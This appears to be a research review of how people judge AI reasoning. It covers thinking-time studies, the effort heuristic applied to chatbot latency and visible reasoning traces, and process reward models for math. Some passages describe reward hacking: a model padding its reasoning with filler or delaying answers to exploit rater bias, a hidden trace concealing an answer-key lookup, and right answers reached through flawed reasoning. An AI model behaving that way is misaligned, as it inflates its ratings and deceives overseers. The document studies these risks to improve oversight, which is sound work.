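If people learn to plan from results, they need results that reflect how well they planned. *Enhancing metacognitive reinforcement learning using reward structures and feedback* (Krueger, Lieder and Griffiths, 2017) tested this with 304 people who planned chains of flights, each with a visible profit or loss. For one group, good planning ended in a profit and short-sighted planning in a loss. The other group got the same problems with all the amounts in each problem shifted up or down together, so that whatever players did, they lost at least 10 dollars on half the problems and made at least 10 on the other half. The shift didn't change how much better the best route was than the others.

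The first group improved with practice, while the second showed no reliable improvement. With four flights to go, the first group looked 2.96 flights ahead on average and the second 2.65, a small gap caused only by noise in the results. The same thing would happen to an overseer who learned to recognize good computation from whether answers were right, on a mixture of very easy and very hard problems.

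### Thinking time in online chess

Chess is a harder test than a web with eight routes, and players have had years to learn it. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people think longer when thinking is worth more, using 12.49 million games (519 million moves) from the website Lichess.

The researchers measured the value of thinking with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. For each position, they found the move it chooses after looking one move ahead and the move it chooses after looking 15 moves ahead. They then evaluated both moves with the deeper search and converted the difference into a chance of winning. In one example, the shallow search chooses to capture a pawn with the queen. The deeper search shows that moving the queen away exposes the king to a forced checkmate, and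 chooses to offer a queen exchange instead. By this measure, thinking is very valuable in that position and has no value in positions where both searches choose the same move.

Players spent longer on positions where thinking was worth more, under all 11 of the site's standard time limits. In a ten-minute game, a move where thinking could add 40 percentage points to the chance of winning took about 6.7 seconds longer than one where it could add nothing. In a one-minute game, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. Stronger players matched their time to the position more closely, and this remained true when the researchers replaced the shallow search with a program trained to imitate weaker players. Russek and colleagues describe the effect of skill as robust but modest.

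Individual players also match their thinking time only loosely to its benefit. Within one game, the correlation between the time spent on a move and the benefit of thinking about it was mostly between about 0.1 and 0.2. An average over millions of games can show a very clear pattern while most individual choices remain hard to predict, so a single long pause is weak evidence that a problem was hard.

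The first measure is flawed because it uses the result of the deep search, which a player can't know before thinking. Russek and colleagues therefore built a second measure, which gives each of five candidate moves a range of possible values and calculates how much a player could expect to gain by finding out which is best. This measure predicted thinking times better than the first. Even in positions where the deep search confirmed the obvious move, players thought longer if the search could easily have favored another move. They were responding to the expected value of computation before they began, which is what an overseer would have to judge. However, the second measure still uses the deep search to determine how uncertain each move's value was.

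Chess players also become less likely to win from a given position as their clock runs down. Russek and colleagues measured this loss by working out how often players won from positions of a given strength with different amounts of time left. Each extra second of thought lowers the chance of winning by more when the player has already spent a long time on the move, and when little time is left. A player who weighed these losses perfectly would think longer in longer games. They would also spend more time on a move as its stakes rose, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Average human thinking times follow both patterns.

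In both games, people respond to the right things when deciding how much to think, but not strongly enough. Players' pace depends less on the time remaining than it should, and they are slowest in the middle of the game. Millions of moves from the same website also show that players adjust their attention less than the best trade-off between better moves and lost time would require. People in the spider game were likewise too insensitive to how far the best route was ahead of the others.

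### What thinking costs a person

Under a chess clock, time spent on one move leaves less for the others, and in the spider game each click costs a fee. Ordinary thinking has no clock or fee, but people still have reason to limit it because they find it tiring or dull and have other things to do.

Psychologists have two common ways of measuring how people weigh mental effort. In an effort-avoidance experiment, a person chooses repeatedly between two tasks that pay the same, one of which takes more mental work, for instance because its rules keep switching. Over time, people tend to favour the easier task. In an effort-discounting experiment, a person chooses between a demanding memory task for more money and an easy one for less, and the experimenter adjusts the smaller sum until the person has no preference. Someone who is indifferent between 2 euros for the hard task and 1.40 for the easy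 one values avoiding the extra effort at 60 cents.

According to Russek and colleagues, many laboratory studies have found that people put in more mental effort when the reward is larger or when effort is more likely to help, though some researchers dispute how well people balance accuracy against time.

People's reluctance to spend effort affects their choices even in experiments that are meant to control the trade-off with a set fee per click. In one such experiment, He and colleagues paid participants 0.2 cents per point. At low stakes with a fee of 1 point, a first click was worth about 1 point after the fee, or 0.2 cents. The average bonus in that version was 10 cents, for a task that took around 14 minutes. A player who didn't bother to click was making a mistake under the game's payoffs, but quite possibly not if their own effort is counted.

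An AI system's computation uses electricity and hardware time and makes a user wait, but an overseer feels none of this. An overseer who judges by feel could therefore be wrong in either direction. They might reject a tedious check because it would take a person half an hour, when the machine needs a fraction of a second, or approve ten pages of working because the first few lines were easy to read. Telling the overseer how much electricity and time a computation would take could help. In the low-stakes spider game, players facing a fee of 5 points made 0.64 clicks a round on average, against 2.59 for players facing a fee of 1, so people respond to a stated fee when the decision is their own.

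### A machine that supervised people's planning

One line of research reverses the roles, with a program overseeing people as they learn to compute. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) built a tutor, described in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, for a version of the spider game in which the possible gains and losses grow along the route. The first stop adds or subtracts up to 4 points, the second up to 8, and the last either 24 or 48. Each click deducts 1 point.

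Looking at a first stop and then moving is worth only half a point after the fee. Looking at a last stop is worth 17 points, because half the time it reveals a gain that averages 36. The best strategy is therefore to look at the ends of the routes first and, as soon as a 48 turns up, to go there without checking the stops on the way.

The tutor worked out the full value of every possible click by reasoning backwards from the end of the planning process. It then scored each of the player's clicks by how far its value fell short of the best available:

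loss = value of the best click − value of the click made

The tutor treated stopping as one of the options, so it also penalised players for moving too soon or looking too long. A mistake froze the game for two seconds plus a time proportional to the loss. Moving without any planning froze it for 42 seconds. During the delay, the tutor highlighted the clicks that would have been better. This is approval-based training with an overseer whose ratings are exact.

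In the first experiment, 151 people played ten training rounds and then 20 test rounds without feedback. On a scale where 0 is a random route and 100 is the best possible strategy, people trained by the tutor averaged 94.4 and those who only practised averaged 77.0. A third group received the same kind of penalty for a bad first move instead of a bad click, and were told which direction would have been best given full information. They averaged 73.5, no better than practice alone, so feedback improved planning only when it was about the planning itself. Tutored players began planning at the ends of the routes in 97.7 per cent of test rounds, compared with about two thirds in the other groups.

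In later experiments, Callaway and colleagues tested how far the benefit extended:

| Test | Trained by the tutor | Feedback on moves | Practice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Longer game with five moves and dearer clicks | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Longer game, a day after training | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Game with equal stakes at every stop, with its own tutor | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
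| Planning a road trip from hotel prices | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

The tutor was only partly successful in the game with equal stakes, where the best strategy is more complicated. Tutored players used something close to that strategy 16.8 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent for players who only practised. The road trip looked nothing like the training game but rewarded the same habit of starting at the destination. There, the tutored players' advantage over those who only practised shrank to about 8 points, and their advantage over those who received feedback on their moves was too small to be reliable.

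Another experiment, with 417 people, tested the delay and the explanation separately. Together they raised the average from 75.8 without feedback to 87.5. The delay alone gave 77.7 and the explanation alone 71.8, neither reliably different from no feedback. The delay alone amounts to a bare score for each step, which is the training signal overseers usually supply. Ten rounds of it produced no measurable learning in these people, although a model in training gets vastly more rounds.

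People also had trouble telling when the strategy applied. In a further experiment, they kept using it in a setting where it had no particular advantage. Callaway and colleagues conclude that such tutors shouldn't be used in practice until people can learn which situations a strategy suits. A follow-up, *Leveraging AI to improve human planning in large partially observable environments* (2023), extended the method to larger problems where the planner sees only part of the situation, giving feedback on increasingly difficult examples.

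People's judgment about computations can therefore improve quickly when they get accurate feedback on the computations themselves. But the tutor could give that feedback only because the training game was small enough for a program to solve exactly, and such problems don't need a human overseer. Overseers could be trained on solved problems and then judge unsolved ones, though the road-trip result suggests that much of the benefit wouldn't carry over.

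### Rating someone else's choices

All of these people were choosing for themselves. An overseer has to rate a choice that somebody or something else made, and people who are good at choosing may not be good at rating.

The nearest evidence concerns how people judge another agent's intelligence. In *Outcome or Strategy?*, Kryven, Ullman and colleagues modelled observers who watch an agent act with incomplete knowledge of its surroundings. In two experiments, some people gave high ratings to decisions that made sense at the time, even if they turned out unluckily, while others favoured whatever turned out to take little effort, even by accident. Hiding the result would not make this second group good overseers, because their ratings were neutral until they saw it.

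Whether people judge others by their plans or by their results depends partly on ability. *Attributed Intelligence* (Kryven, 2018) found that people who plan less well are more likely to judge by results. *Plans or Outcomes* (Kryven, Ullman and colleagues, 2021) concluded that people judge by the plan when they have enough context and mental capacity to follow it, and by the outcome otherwise. An overseer reading a long trace in an unfamiliar subject is short of both context and capacity. This is a reason to select overseers who plan well and to give them time and background.

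Still, these observers were rating how intelligent an agent seemed from its actions in the world, not how valuable a computation was. People who steer a chess engine by hand come closer in that they choose computations for a machine to run, but they don't rate them. The spider game could directly test whether people can estimate a computation's value. An experimenter would show one person another player's half-finished round, ask for a rating of the next click before its payoff appears, and compare the rating with the computed value. The click experiments, the chess study and the tutor don't include this test.

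Ratings are likely to be worse than choices because the value of a click can depend on what the player will do next, which the player usually knows and a rater has to guess. The rater also spends none of their own points or effort on the click, so nothing reminds them that it uses both.

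## Judging an AI by how long it thinks

An overseer who doesn't pay for a computation can usually still see that it took time. A chatbot user may wait two seconds or twenty for an answer, and many products show some reasoning text during the wait. To find out whether such signs affect ratings, researchers keep the quality of the result the same and vary only how much work seems to have gone into it. Because the extra work doesn't improve the answer, someone rating only the answer should ignore the wait, and someone who also considers the resources used should rate the slower answer lower.

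### The effort heuristic

People often judge how good human work is by how much effort seems to have gone into it. The psychologist Justin Kruger and colleagues described this habit, the effort heuristic, in 2004. They asked people to rate a poem, telling some that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and others 18. Those told 18 hours rated it higher and thought a magazine would pay more for it. In another experiment, half the participants heard that one painting had taken 4 hours and a second one 26, while the other half heard the reverse. Each group tended to prefer the painting that had supposedly taken longer. Self-described art experts relied on the hours as much as novices did. In a third experiment, on medieval armour, the stated hours influenced judgments more when the picture was blurred.

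Judging work by the effort behind it is reasonable up to a point. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* explains that work given prolonged attention usually turns out better, so effort is a fair clue when quality is hard to assess. But the evidence that people judge this way is mixed. According to FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, Ziano and colleagues tried to repeat the first two experiments in 2023. They reproduced the painting result but not the poem result, and a second, revised attempt at the poem gave mixed results.

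People's beliefs about a task also affect what they infer from effort. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, reminded some participants that good art takes effort and others that it takes talent, and the two groups drew different conclusions from the same information. Raters may likewise respond differently to a slow machine depending on whether they think its task should take long.

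### Slow algorithms and slow colleagues

*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 participants. In the first, people imagined working as university admissions officers and read that a colleague, or a statistical algorithm called StatCast, had predicted how well a student would do. The prediction came "immediately" or "after a long pause", and participants rated how accurate it was likely to be. The other studies used predictions about sales, staff absences and football matches.

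The table gives the effect of slowness on perceived quality in standardised units, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect and 0.8 a large one. A plus sign means that people rated slow predictions as better than fast ones.

| Study | Prediction | Participants | Human | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Student success | 304 | +0.25 | −0.11 |
| 2 | Sales | 302 | +0.15 | −0.14 |
| 3 | Sales, with questions about effort | 486 | +0.85 | −0.14 |
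| 4a | Student success, easy or difficult | 100 | +0.67 | not reliable |
| 4b | Staff absence, easy or difficult | 100 | +0.43 | not reliable |
| 5 | Football | 236 | not tested | −0.26 |
| 7 | Football, with a cash bonus | 200 | not tested | −0.39 |

The penalty for slow algorithms was mostly small, and smaller than the benefit for slow humans. The largest number, +0.85, comes from a study whose accuracy question reminded people of the response time, and the reminder may have inflated it.

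In the sixth study, participants rated how readily they would drop the algorithm's prediction and consult a colleague. On a 7-point scale, they averaged 3.90 after a slow prediction and 3.48 after a fast one. A separate group that knew nothing about timing averaged 3.54, so slowness seems to have put people off more than speed attracted them. In the seventh study, participants chose three of 12 football predictions and earned five pence for each that came true. The predictions were labelled slow or fast at random, so the labels carried no information about accuracy. Even so, 63.5 per cent of the choices were predictions labelled fast. The share was higher among Americans, who knew less about the English league, than among Britons.

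Efendić and colleagues attribute the difference between humans and algorithms to how hard people think the task is for each. In the third study, 81 per cent said predicting sales was difficult for a human, and 79 per cent said it was easy for an algorithm. People thought slower predictions took more effort, whether a human or an algorithm made them. Those who thought a colleague had put more effort into a prediction also thought it more accurate, but for the algorithm, perceived effort was unrelated to perceived accuracy.

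This explains why slowness doesn't help an algorithm, but not why it hurts. Efendić and colleagues speculate that people may take slowness as a sign of a bug. In their fourth study, they varied difficulty by telling participants that the forecaster had either nine or ten useful pieces of information about a case, or only one or two. When information was scarce, people thought slow predictions were more accurate than fast ones, with no reliable difference between human and algorithmic forecasters. In a supplementary study, people also preferred slow predictions when the algorithm had average expertise.

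### Waiting for a chatbot's first word

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 American participants use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for three tasks, such as inventing a slogan or advising a coworker who can't concentrate at home. Depending on the group, the first word of every answer appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and the rest followed at 25 tokens (word fragments) a second. During the wait, the screen showed a pulsing cursor with no label such as "thinking".

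On a 7-point scale, participants rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 after a 2-second delay, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. The 2-second rating was reliably lower than both others (p = 0.008 and p = 0.040), which did not differ reliably from each other. Usefulness ratings differed reliably only between the 2-second and 9-second groups, at 6.19 and 6.44 (p = 0.021). The delay had no reliable effect on ratings of clarity, relevance, understanding of the task, trust, or whether the answers met expectations.

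The effects were modest, with the delay accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation in thoughtfulness ratings and 3 per cent in usefulness ratings. Testing seven ratings also makes it more likely that at least one result is due to chance. A simple correction for this would require an overall p below about 0.0071. Thoughtfulness (0.007) only just passes and usefulness (0.028) fails, so the usefulness finding needs to be repeated before anyone builds on it.

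The participants' comments fit the idea that they took time as a sign of effort. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 45 per cent said it made little or no difference, and 31 per cent took it to mean the AI was thinking or processing. Another 14 per cent suspected a technical problem, mostly in the 20-second groups, where one person wondered whether their internet connection had failed. Only 7 per cent described frustration or anxiety.

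The wait may also have improved some answers by leading people to write better prompts. A few people in the 9-second groups used the time to reread the instructions or plan their next question, and some in the 20-second groups packed more into each prompt to avoid waiting again. The groups sent similar numbers of prompts, but the content of those prompts may have differed. A cleaner test would show people identical finished answers after different delays. Tan and colleagues cite a study of image generators that comes close to this, in which users often took longer waits to mean the AI was thinking harder, and sometimes rated the images higher although the content was identical.

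### Showing text that looks like thinking

A visible reasoning trace gives raters something to read while they wait. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, tested a simple version with 234 people who told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. One group saw five seconds of "thinking" text with a promise of empathy, a second saw text with a promise of reliable expertise, and a third saw no thinking text. The chatbot then gave a short suggestion, which GPT-4o wrote from the same instructions in every group. The thinking text expressed good intentions but contained no reasoning, so it did not improve the advice.

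The thinking text still changed how people rated the chatbot. Those who saw the expertise text gave it 71.6 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 61.7 from those who saw no thinking text. The empathy text raised ratings of warmth from 4.01 to 4.71 on a 7-point scale. Ratings of competence, however, did not differ reliably between the groups, ranging from 5.19 to 5.58.

The groups with thinking text also waited five seconds longer than the group without it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reading from the effect of waiting. Some participants mentioned the time itself. One felt that the chatbot had taken time to answer "mindfully", and another said that the processing gave them confidence. But several people expected a deeper answer after reading the thinking text and were disappointed by a brief, basic one.

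*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports that the more effort participants saw in human replies relative to AI replies, the higher they rated the human replies relative to the AI ones. This is only a correlation, and readers may assume that a good reply took more effort. Participants also saw more effort in the AI replies than in the human ones, so they did not assume that a machine's work is effortless.

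### Why slowness hurt in one study and helped in another

The length of the delay doesn't explain the difference. In the football study with a bonus, fast predictions supposedly took between 0.9 and 2.9 seconds and slow ones between 10.9 and 12.9. Those times are close to the 2 and 9 seconds in Tan and colleagues' study, yet people preferred the fast predictions in the football study and rated the slower answers higher in Tan and colleagues'.

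Part of the conflict arises because the two studies asked different questions. In 2020, Efendić and colleagues mostly asked about accuracy, though their participants also believed that slow algorithms had worked harder. In 2026, Tan and colleagues found their clearest effect when they asked about thoughtfulness, which is close to asking how much effort went into the answer. Their closest question to accuracy was about trust in the information, and delay had no reliable effect on that. The studies therefore agree that people see slowness as a sign of effort, and only the weaker result on usefulness suggests that people now value a machine's effort more.

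If that result holds, the possible reasons for the change are all conjecture. People may think that advising a friend about a career is harder for a machine than predicting sales. The experiment that varied the difficulty of predictions supports this idea, but Tan and colleagues did not ask how hard the tasks seemed. The type of task may also matter, since a formula could produce a numerical forecast at once, whereas a piece of writing can always be revised again. But Tan and colleagues found no sign that the effect of delay differed between writing and advice.

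People have also become familiar with reasoning models, which developers describe as slower but more accurate. A user who has learned this might take a pause as a good sign. Tan and colleagues recruited only people who used AI assistants at least once a month, so their data can't show whether experience matters. Researchers could test this idea by repeating the football study, telling half the participants that the forecaster is a statistical formula and the rest that it is a reasoning model.

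Both reactions are mistakes in ratings used for training. The delays in these experiments carried no information about quality, so an accurate rater would have ignored them. Participants were judging how accurate the predictions were, not how much computation they used, so saving computation was not a reason to mark down the slow ones.

### What a reward model would learn

Most reward models take text as input, without any record of how long it took to produce. If raters prefer answers that they waited for, the reward model can only learn that preference through features of the text. Length is a likely candidate, because longer answers take longer to write. One of Tan and colleagues' participants made a similar connection, assuming that the wait was due to the amount of information in the answer. If the reward model's input also includes the trace, it can reward a long trace directly.

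Raters may also like length for its own sake, which would help explain the push towards longer reasoning that De Sabbata and colleagues described. Delay, trace length and answer length all rise together, so ordinary ratings can't show which one the rater is responding to.

Even a small bonus of this kind changes how much reasoning maximizes a model's reward. Suppose the first block of 100 tokens improves an answer by 0.40, the second by 0.20, and so on, halving each time, and the developer deducts 0.08 per block. The third block is worth 0.10 and the fourth 0.05, so the model should stop after 300 tokens. If raters unknowingly add 0.05 per block, the fourth earns 0.10 and the model writes it, even though it improves the answer by less than the 0.08 penalty. With a bonus of 0.08 or more per block, the model would never have a reason to stop. If raters instead deduct another 0.05 per block,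 as people who distrust slow algorithms might, the third block earns only 0.05 and the model stops too early.

A real bonus would probably level off, since thoughtfulness ratings hardly changed between 9 and 20 seconds. That would limit the waste on each question, but the model would still have a reason to delay answers it could give at once. It also wouldn't need to do anything useful with the time. At 25 tokens a second, 175 tokens of any text fill the seven seconds between the shorter delays, and it is easier for a model to learn to write filler than to find its own mistakes.

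The bias may be worst where developers most need a human judge. The results with blurred armour and with Americans betting on English football both suggest that people rely more on signs of effort or speed when they know less about what they are rating. A rater who can check the answer needs these signs less.

### Hiding the clock and the trace

The simplest remedy is to give raters finished answers, all after the same delay and without the trace. Tan and colleagues' software already held back each answer until a set time, so a training team could do the same. A short delay may even help raters, since Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) found in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* that slowing an algorithm down can help people judge its accuracy. That is different from rating slow answers higher, and an equal delay gives no answer an advantage.

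The length of the answer is still visible, so a team can have raters compare answers of similar length, or estimate how much length adds to a rating and subtract that amount. This correction needs care because some answers are better for being long. People don't need to estimate the model's own computation, since software can count the tokens and apply a penalty for each one at a rate the developer sets.

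Teams that want to keep showing the trace can first measure the bias by giving randomly chosen raters the same answer after different delays. If the effect is about 0.3 standard deviations, as large as the difference in thoughtfulness between 2 and 9 seconds, they would need roughly 160 raters per delay for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, compared with the 80 or so that Tan and colleagues had.

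If the trace is hidden, however, raters can't tell whether the model checked its work or opened a file with the answer key. A team could have one group rate finished answers and another read traces only for unacceptable steps, with no say over how long the model should think. The second group would still have to understand the traces, which is a separate problem from being impressed by them.

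## Human labels on the steps of mathematical solutions

Checking a reasoning trace only for mistakes is most clear-cut in mathematics, where a step usually either follows from the earlier ones or doesn't. The largest experiments on human judgments of single reasoning steps have therefore used mathematical solutions. People give each step a step label, which rates that step alone instead of the final answer. A reward model trained on these labels is called a process reward model. An outcome reward model learns only to predict whether the final answer is right, so it needs no human labellers when a program can check the answers.

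### Marking the first major mistake

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two approaches at DeepMind on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a language model's solution, and marked the first step that contained a major mistake. A step contained a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right solution. Every step before the marked one counted as correct, and every later one as incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

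Of 91 candidates, 21 passed a qualifying test, and the researchers later dropped the work of four who agreed with other annotators less than 75 per cent of the time. The rest agreed on the first mistake in 92 per cent of cases, though this figure is slightly inflated because the researchers used the same problems to decide whom to drop. Agreement was weaker for solutions with a right final answer. Annotators agreed 87 per cent of the time on whether every step in such a solution was sound, but nearly all of these solutions look sound, so people marking at random at the same overall rate would agree about 80 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.34 for this judgement, compared with 0.915 for locating the first mistake. One annotator rejected a solution that the researchers considered correct because it had a blank line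 before the answer.

The human labels improved the results only slightly, perhaps partly because the outcome reward model had learned to check steps by itself. When a reward model helped choose among 96 solutions per problem, the final answer was wrong 14.1 per cent of the time with the process reward model and 14.8 per cent with the outcome reward model. The outcome reward model's predictions matched the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, more often than they matched the final-answer labels it was trained on (77 per cent).

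Supervising the reasoning made more difference when there was no reward model. A model rewarded only for right answers gave wrong final answers about as often as one trained to imitate human-written solutions (23.5 against 22.3 per cent). But 19.8 per cent of its right answers came with flawed reasoning, compared with 11.4 per cent for the model trained on human solutions. In one case, the model rewarded only for right answers wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still correctly worked out how many face masks a man uses in two days.

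### PRM800K

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and far more labels. A model built on GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, with one step per line. The dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

Labellers could rate a step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, and contained only computations that were easy to verify. A positive step met the same conditions and also made progress towards the solution. All other steps were negative. Labellers saw the right final answer but no worked solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one route.

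The distinction between neutral and positive steps is the closest PRM800K comes to a judgment about the value of computation, but it had almost no influence on the results. When Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as good in scoring solutions, the reward model picked a right answer for 78.2 per cent of the test problems, compared with 77.4 per cent when they counted them as bad. They chose to count them as good, so their score does not distinguish a step that makes progress from one that merely does no harm.

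The early labelling had shown that this difference matters. In the first phase, labellers rated several possible next steps, and the solution continued from one they had rated positive, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made slow progress. OpenAI responded by showing labellers complete solutions and ending the task at the first negative step. This saved labellers' time, but it didn't teach the reward model to mark down slow progress.

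To qualify for this second phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75 per cent of the time on 30 test questions. The researchers then mixed more test questions into the ordinary work to find labellers whose quality was slipping. All of these questions tested whether labellers caught incorrect steps, not whether two labellers would agree on which steps were neutral and which were positive.

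The labels were clearly useful for choosing answers. The process reward model scored 78.2 per cent when picking one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, while the outcome reward model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model picked a right answer 72.9 per cent of the time and the outcome reward model 63.8 per cent. The two models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained several small reward models on identical solutions. The models trained on step labels again did better.

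In all of these tests, however, the reward model only chose among finished solutions and was not used to train the model that wrote them. The results therefore show that human labels help to find a sound solution among many. They don't show that labels teach a model what to compute next. The scoring rule also multiplies the estimated chances that each step is correct, which puts long solutions at a disadvantage. If every step scores 0.99, a 10-step solution scores 0.90 and a 30-step one 0.74. The rule thus unintentionally penalizes extra computation, regardless of what the added steps achieve.

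### A correct step can be worth nothing

Suppose a model has a 0.40 chance of solving a problem, and its next step restates the question. The restatement is true and easy to verify, so a labeller calls it neutral and the scoring rule counts it as good. But the step used computation and left the model's chance of success at 0.40, so its step advantage is zero.

Suppose the model instead writes that the answer is 12, which is wrong. It usually then substitutes the number into the equation, and here that check would show that 12 is too large, which narrows the search. The model's chance of success therefore rises to 0.70 just after the guess, a step advantage of +0.30. The guess still counts as a mistake under both DeepMind's and OpenAI's instructions. In PRM800K's second phase, the labeller would stop at the guess, before reaching the check that made it useful.

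Labels for correctness can accommodate trial and error if the model presents its guesses as guesses. In one of Lightman and colleagues' examples, a solution tries one number, notes that it fails, and tries another that works, and the reward model accepts every step. A step like "try 12" isn't false even if 12 fails, because it doesn't claim that 12 is the answer. A model trained on such labels might learn to phrase its guesses more carefully, which would be an improvement, but it wouldn't learn which guesses are worth making.

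### Labels from reruns

Reruns can replace the labellers wherever the right answer is known. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, had a language model continue eight times from each step of a solution, and labelled the step by how the continuations ended. They considered two labels:

soft label = share of the reruns that reach the right answer

hard label = 1 if at least one rerun reaches it, otherwise 0

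They trained mainly on hard labels, for about 440,000 solutions. They also labelled 160 steps from GSM8K by hand, and the hard labels from four reruns matched the human labels 86 per cent of the time. More reruns lowered the match rate, because the model was more likely to reach the right answer from a bad step at least once by luck. If the model recovers from a bad step one time in ten, the step has a 34 per cent chance of being labelled good with four reruns and a 57 per cent chance with eight.

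Reward models trained on these labels beat outcome reward models. When used to choose among 256 solutions that one large model wrote for each MATH problem, they reached 44.5 per cent accuracy, against 40.4 per cent for outcome reward models. When used as the reward in reinforcement learning, they raised a smaller model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent, while an outcome reward raised it to 31.3 per cent. They also beat a reward model trained on PRM800K, but that comparison favoured Math-Shepherd, whose dataset was four times as large and whose labelled solutions were more like those in the test.

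The soft and hard labels both measure how good the model's position is after a step, not how much the step improved it. The restatement above would get an expected soft label of 0.40, and the useful guess would get 0.70. A blunder that lowers the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.80 would get 0.80, the highest of the three. All three would nearly always get a hard label of 1. Subtracting the previous step's soft label gives an estimate of step advantage, but with eight reruns before the step and eight after it, the useful guess's gain of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.24. A reward model trained on many such labels can average out some of that noise.

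### Rewarding progress under a second model

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reject the idea that step rewards should mainly measure correctness. They point out that a model may need to write simple, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it discovers the answer. They reward progress instead:

A(s, a; μ) = Q(s, a; μ) − V(s; μ)

Here s is the problem and the steps so far, a is the next step, and μ is a second model called the prover. V is the prover's chance of reaching the right answer if it takes over at s, and Q is its chance if it takes over after a. Their difference, A, is the step advantage for the prover. Training adds it to an ordinary outcome term for the model being trained, π, with a weight α:

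reward(s, a) = Q(s, a; π) + α · A(s, a; μ)

The prover has to differ from the model in training, because ordinary reinforcement learning already uses the model's own step advantages, and adding them again gives the same update as rewarding the outcome alone. A very weak prover fails wherever it takes over and a very strong one succeeds everywhere, so their success rates don't distinguish good steps from bad ones. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps by a strong prover's chance of success, rather than by how much each step changed that chance, the trained models only rephrased the question. The prover could solve the problem after any rephrasing, so each one earned a high reward.

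One way to make a prover of moderate strength is to let the original model try K times and count a success if any attempt is right. Suppose a step raises the model's chance of success on a single attempt from 0.10 to 0.20. With four attempts, the prover's chance rises from 0.34 to 0.59, which makes the step's benefit much easier to see. With 32 attempts, it rises only from 0.97 to 0.999. In the experiments, four attempts also worked better than two or 32.

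Setlur and colleagues tested the method on MATH with Google's Gemma models in three sizes. In one test, a program extended several partial solutions at once and used the combined score to decide which to continue, so the score directly controlled where the computation went. This search was more than 8 per cent more accurate than writing complete solutions and letting an outcome reward model choose, and it needed between a fifth and two thirds of the computation to reach the same accuracy. In reinforcement learning, adding the progress reward improved test accuracy by more than 7 per cent over an outcome reward alone and needed about a sixth as many samples. The smallest model was the best prover in these tests, even when the model being trained was larger.

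That last result is encouraging for human oversight, since it suggests that a judge does not have to be more capable than the system it judges. It also suggests that experts could misjudge steps, because someone who could finish the problem from any point may not notice which steps would help a weaker solver.

If each step's progress is measured exactly, the total over a solution equals the prover's final chance of success minus its initial chance. A model therefore can't gain by making a mistake and then repairing it, or by rephrasing the question ten times. But it isn't penalized for the rephrasings either, because step advantage doesn't subtract anything for the computation used.

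### Comparing people, models and reruns

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models find the first error in a solution. It has 3,400 solutions, many to Olympiad-level problems, labelled by annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics. Even these experts hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three experts labelled each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same label. The researchers discarded about 30 per cent of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed.

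| Problem set | Right answers with a flawed step | First three experts agreed on a flawed solution | First three experts agreed on a sound solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

The agreement figures cover only the solutions that the researchers kept, so agreement across all solutions was lower. The first column shows a problem for rerun labels. If half the solutions that reach the right answer to hard problems contain a flawed step, then many flawed steps lead to right answers, and reruns will mark those steps as good.

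Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on labels from each source in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. The score for finding errors is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, so a model can't score well by marking every solution as flawed or every solution as sound. The last column shows how often the solution the reward model chose from eight had the right answer.

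| Source of the labels | Training samples | Finding the first error | Right answer among eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Reruns (new data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

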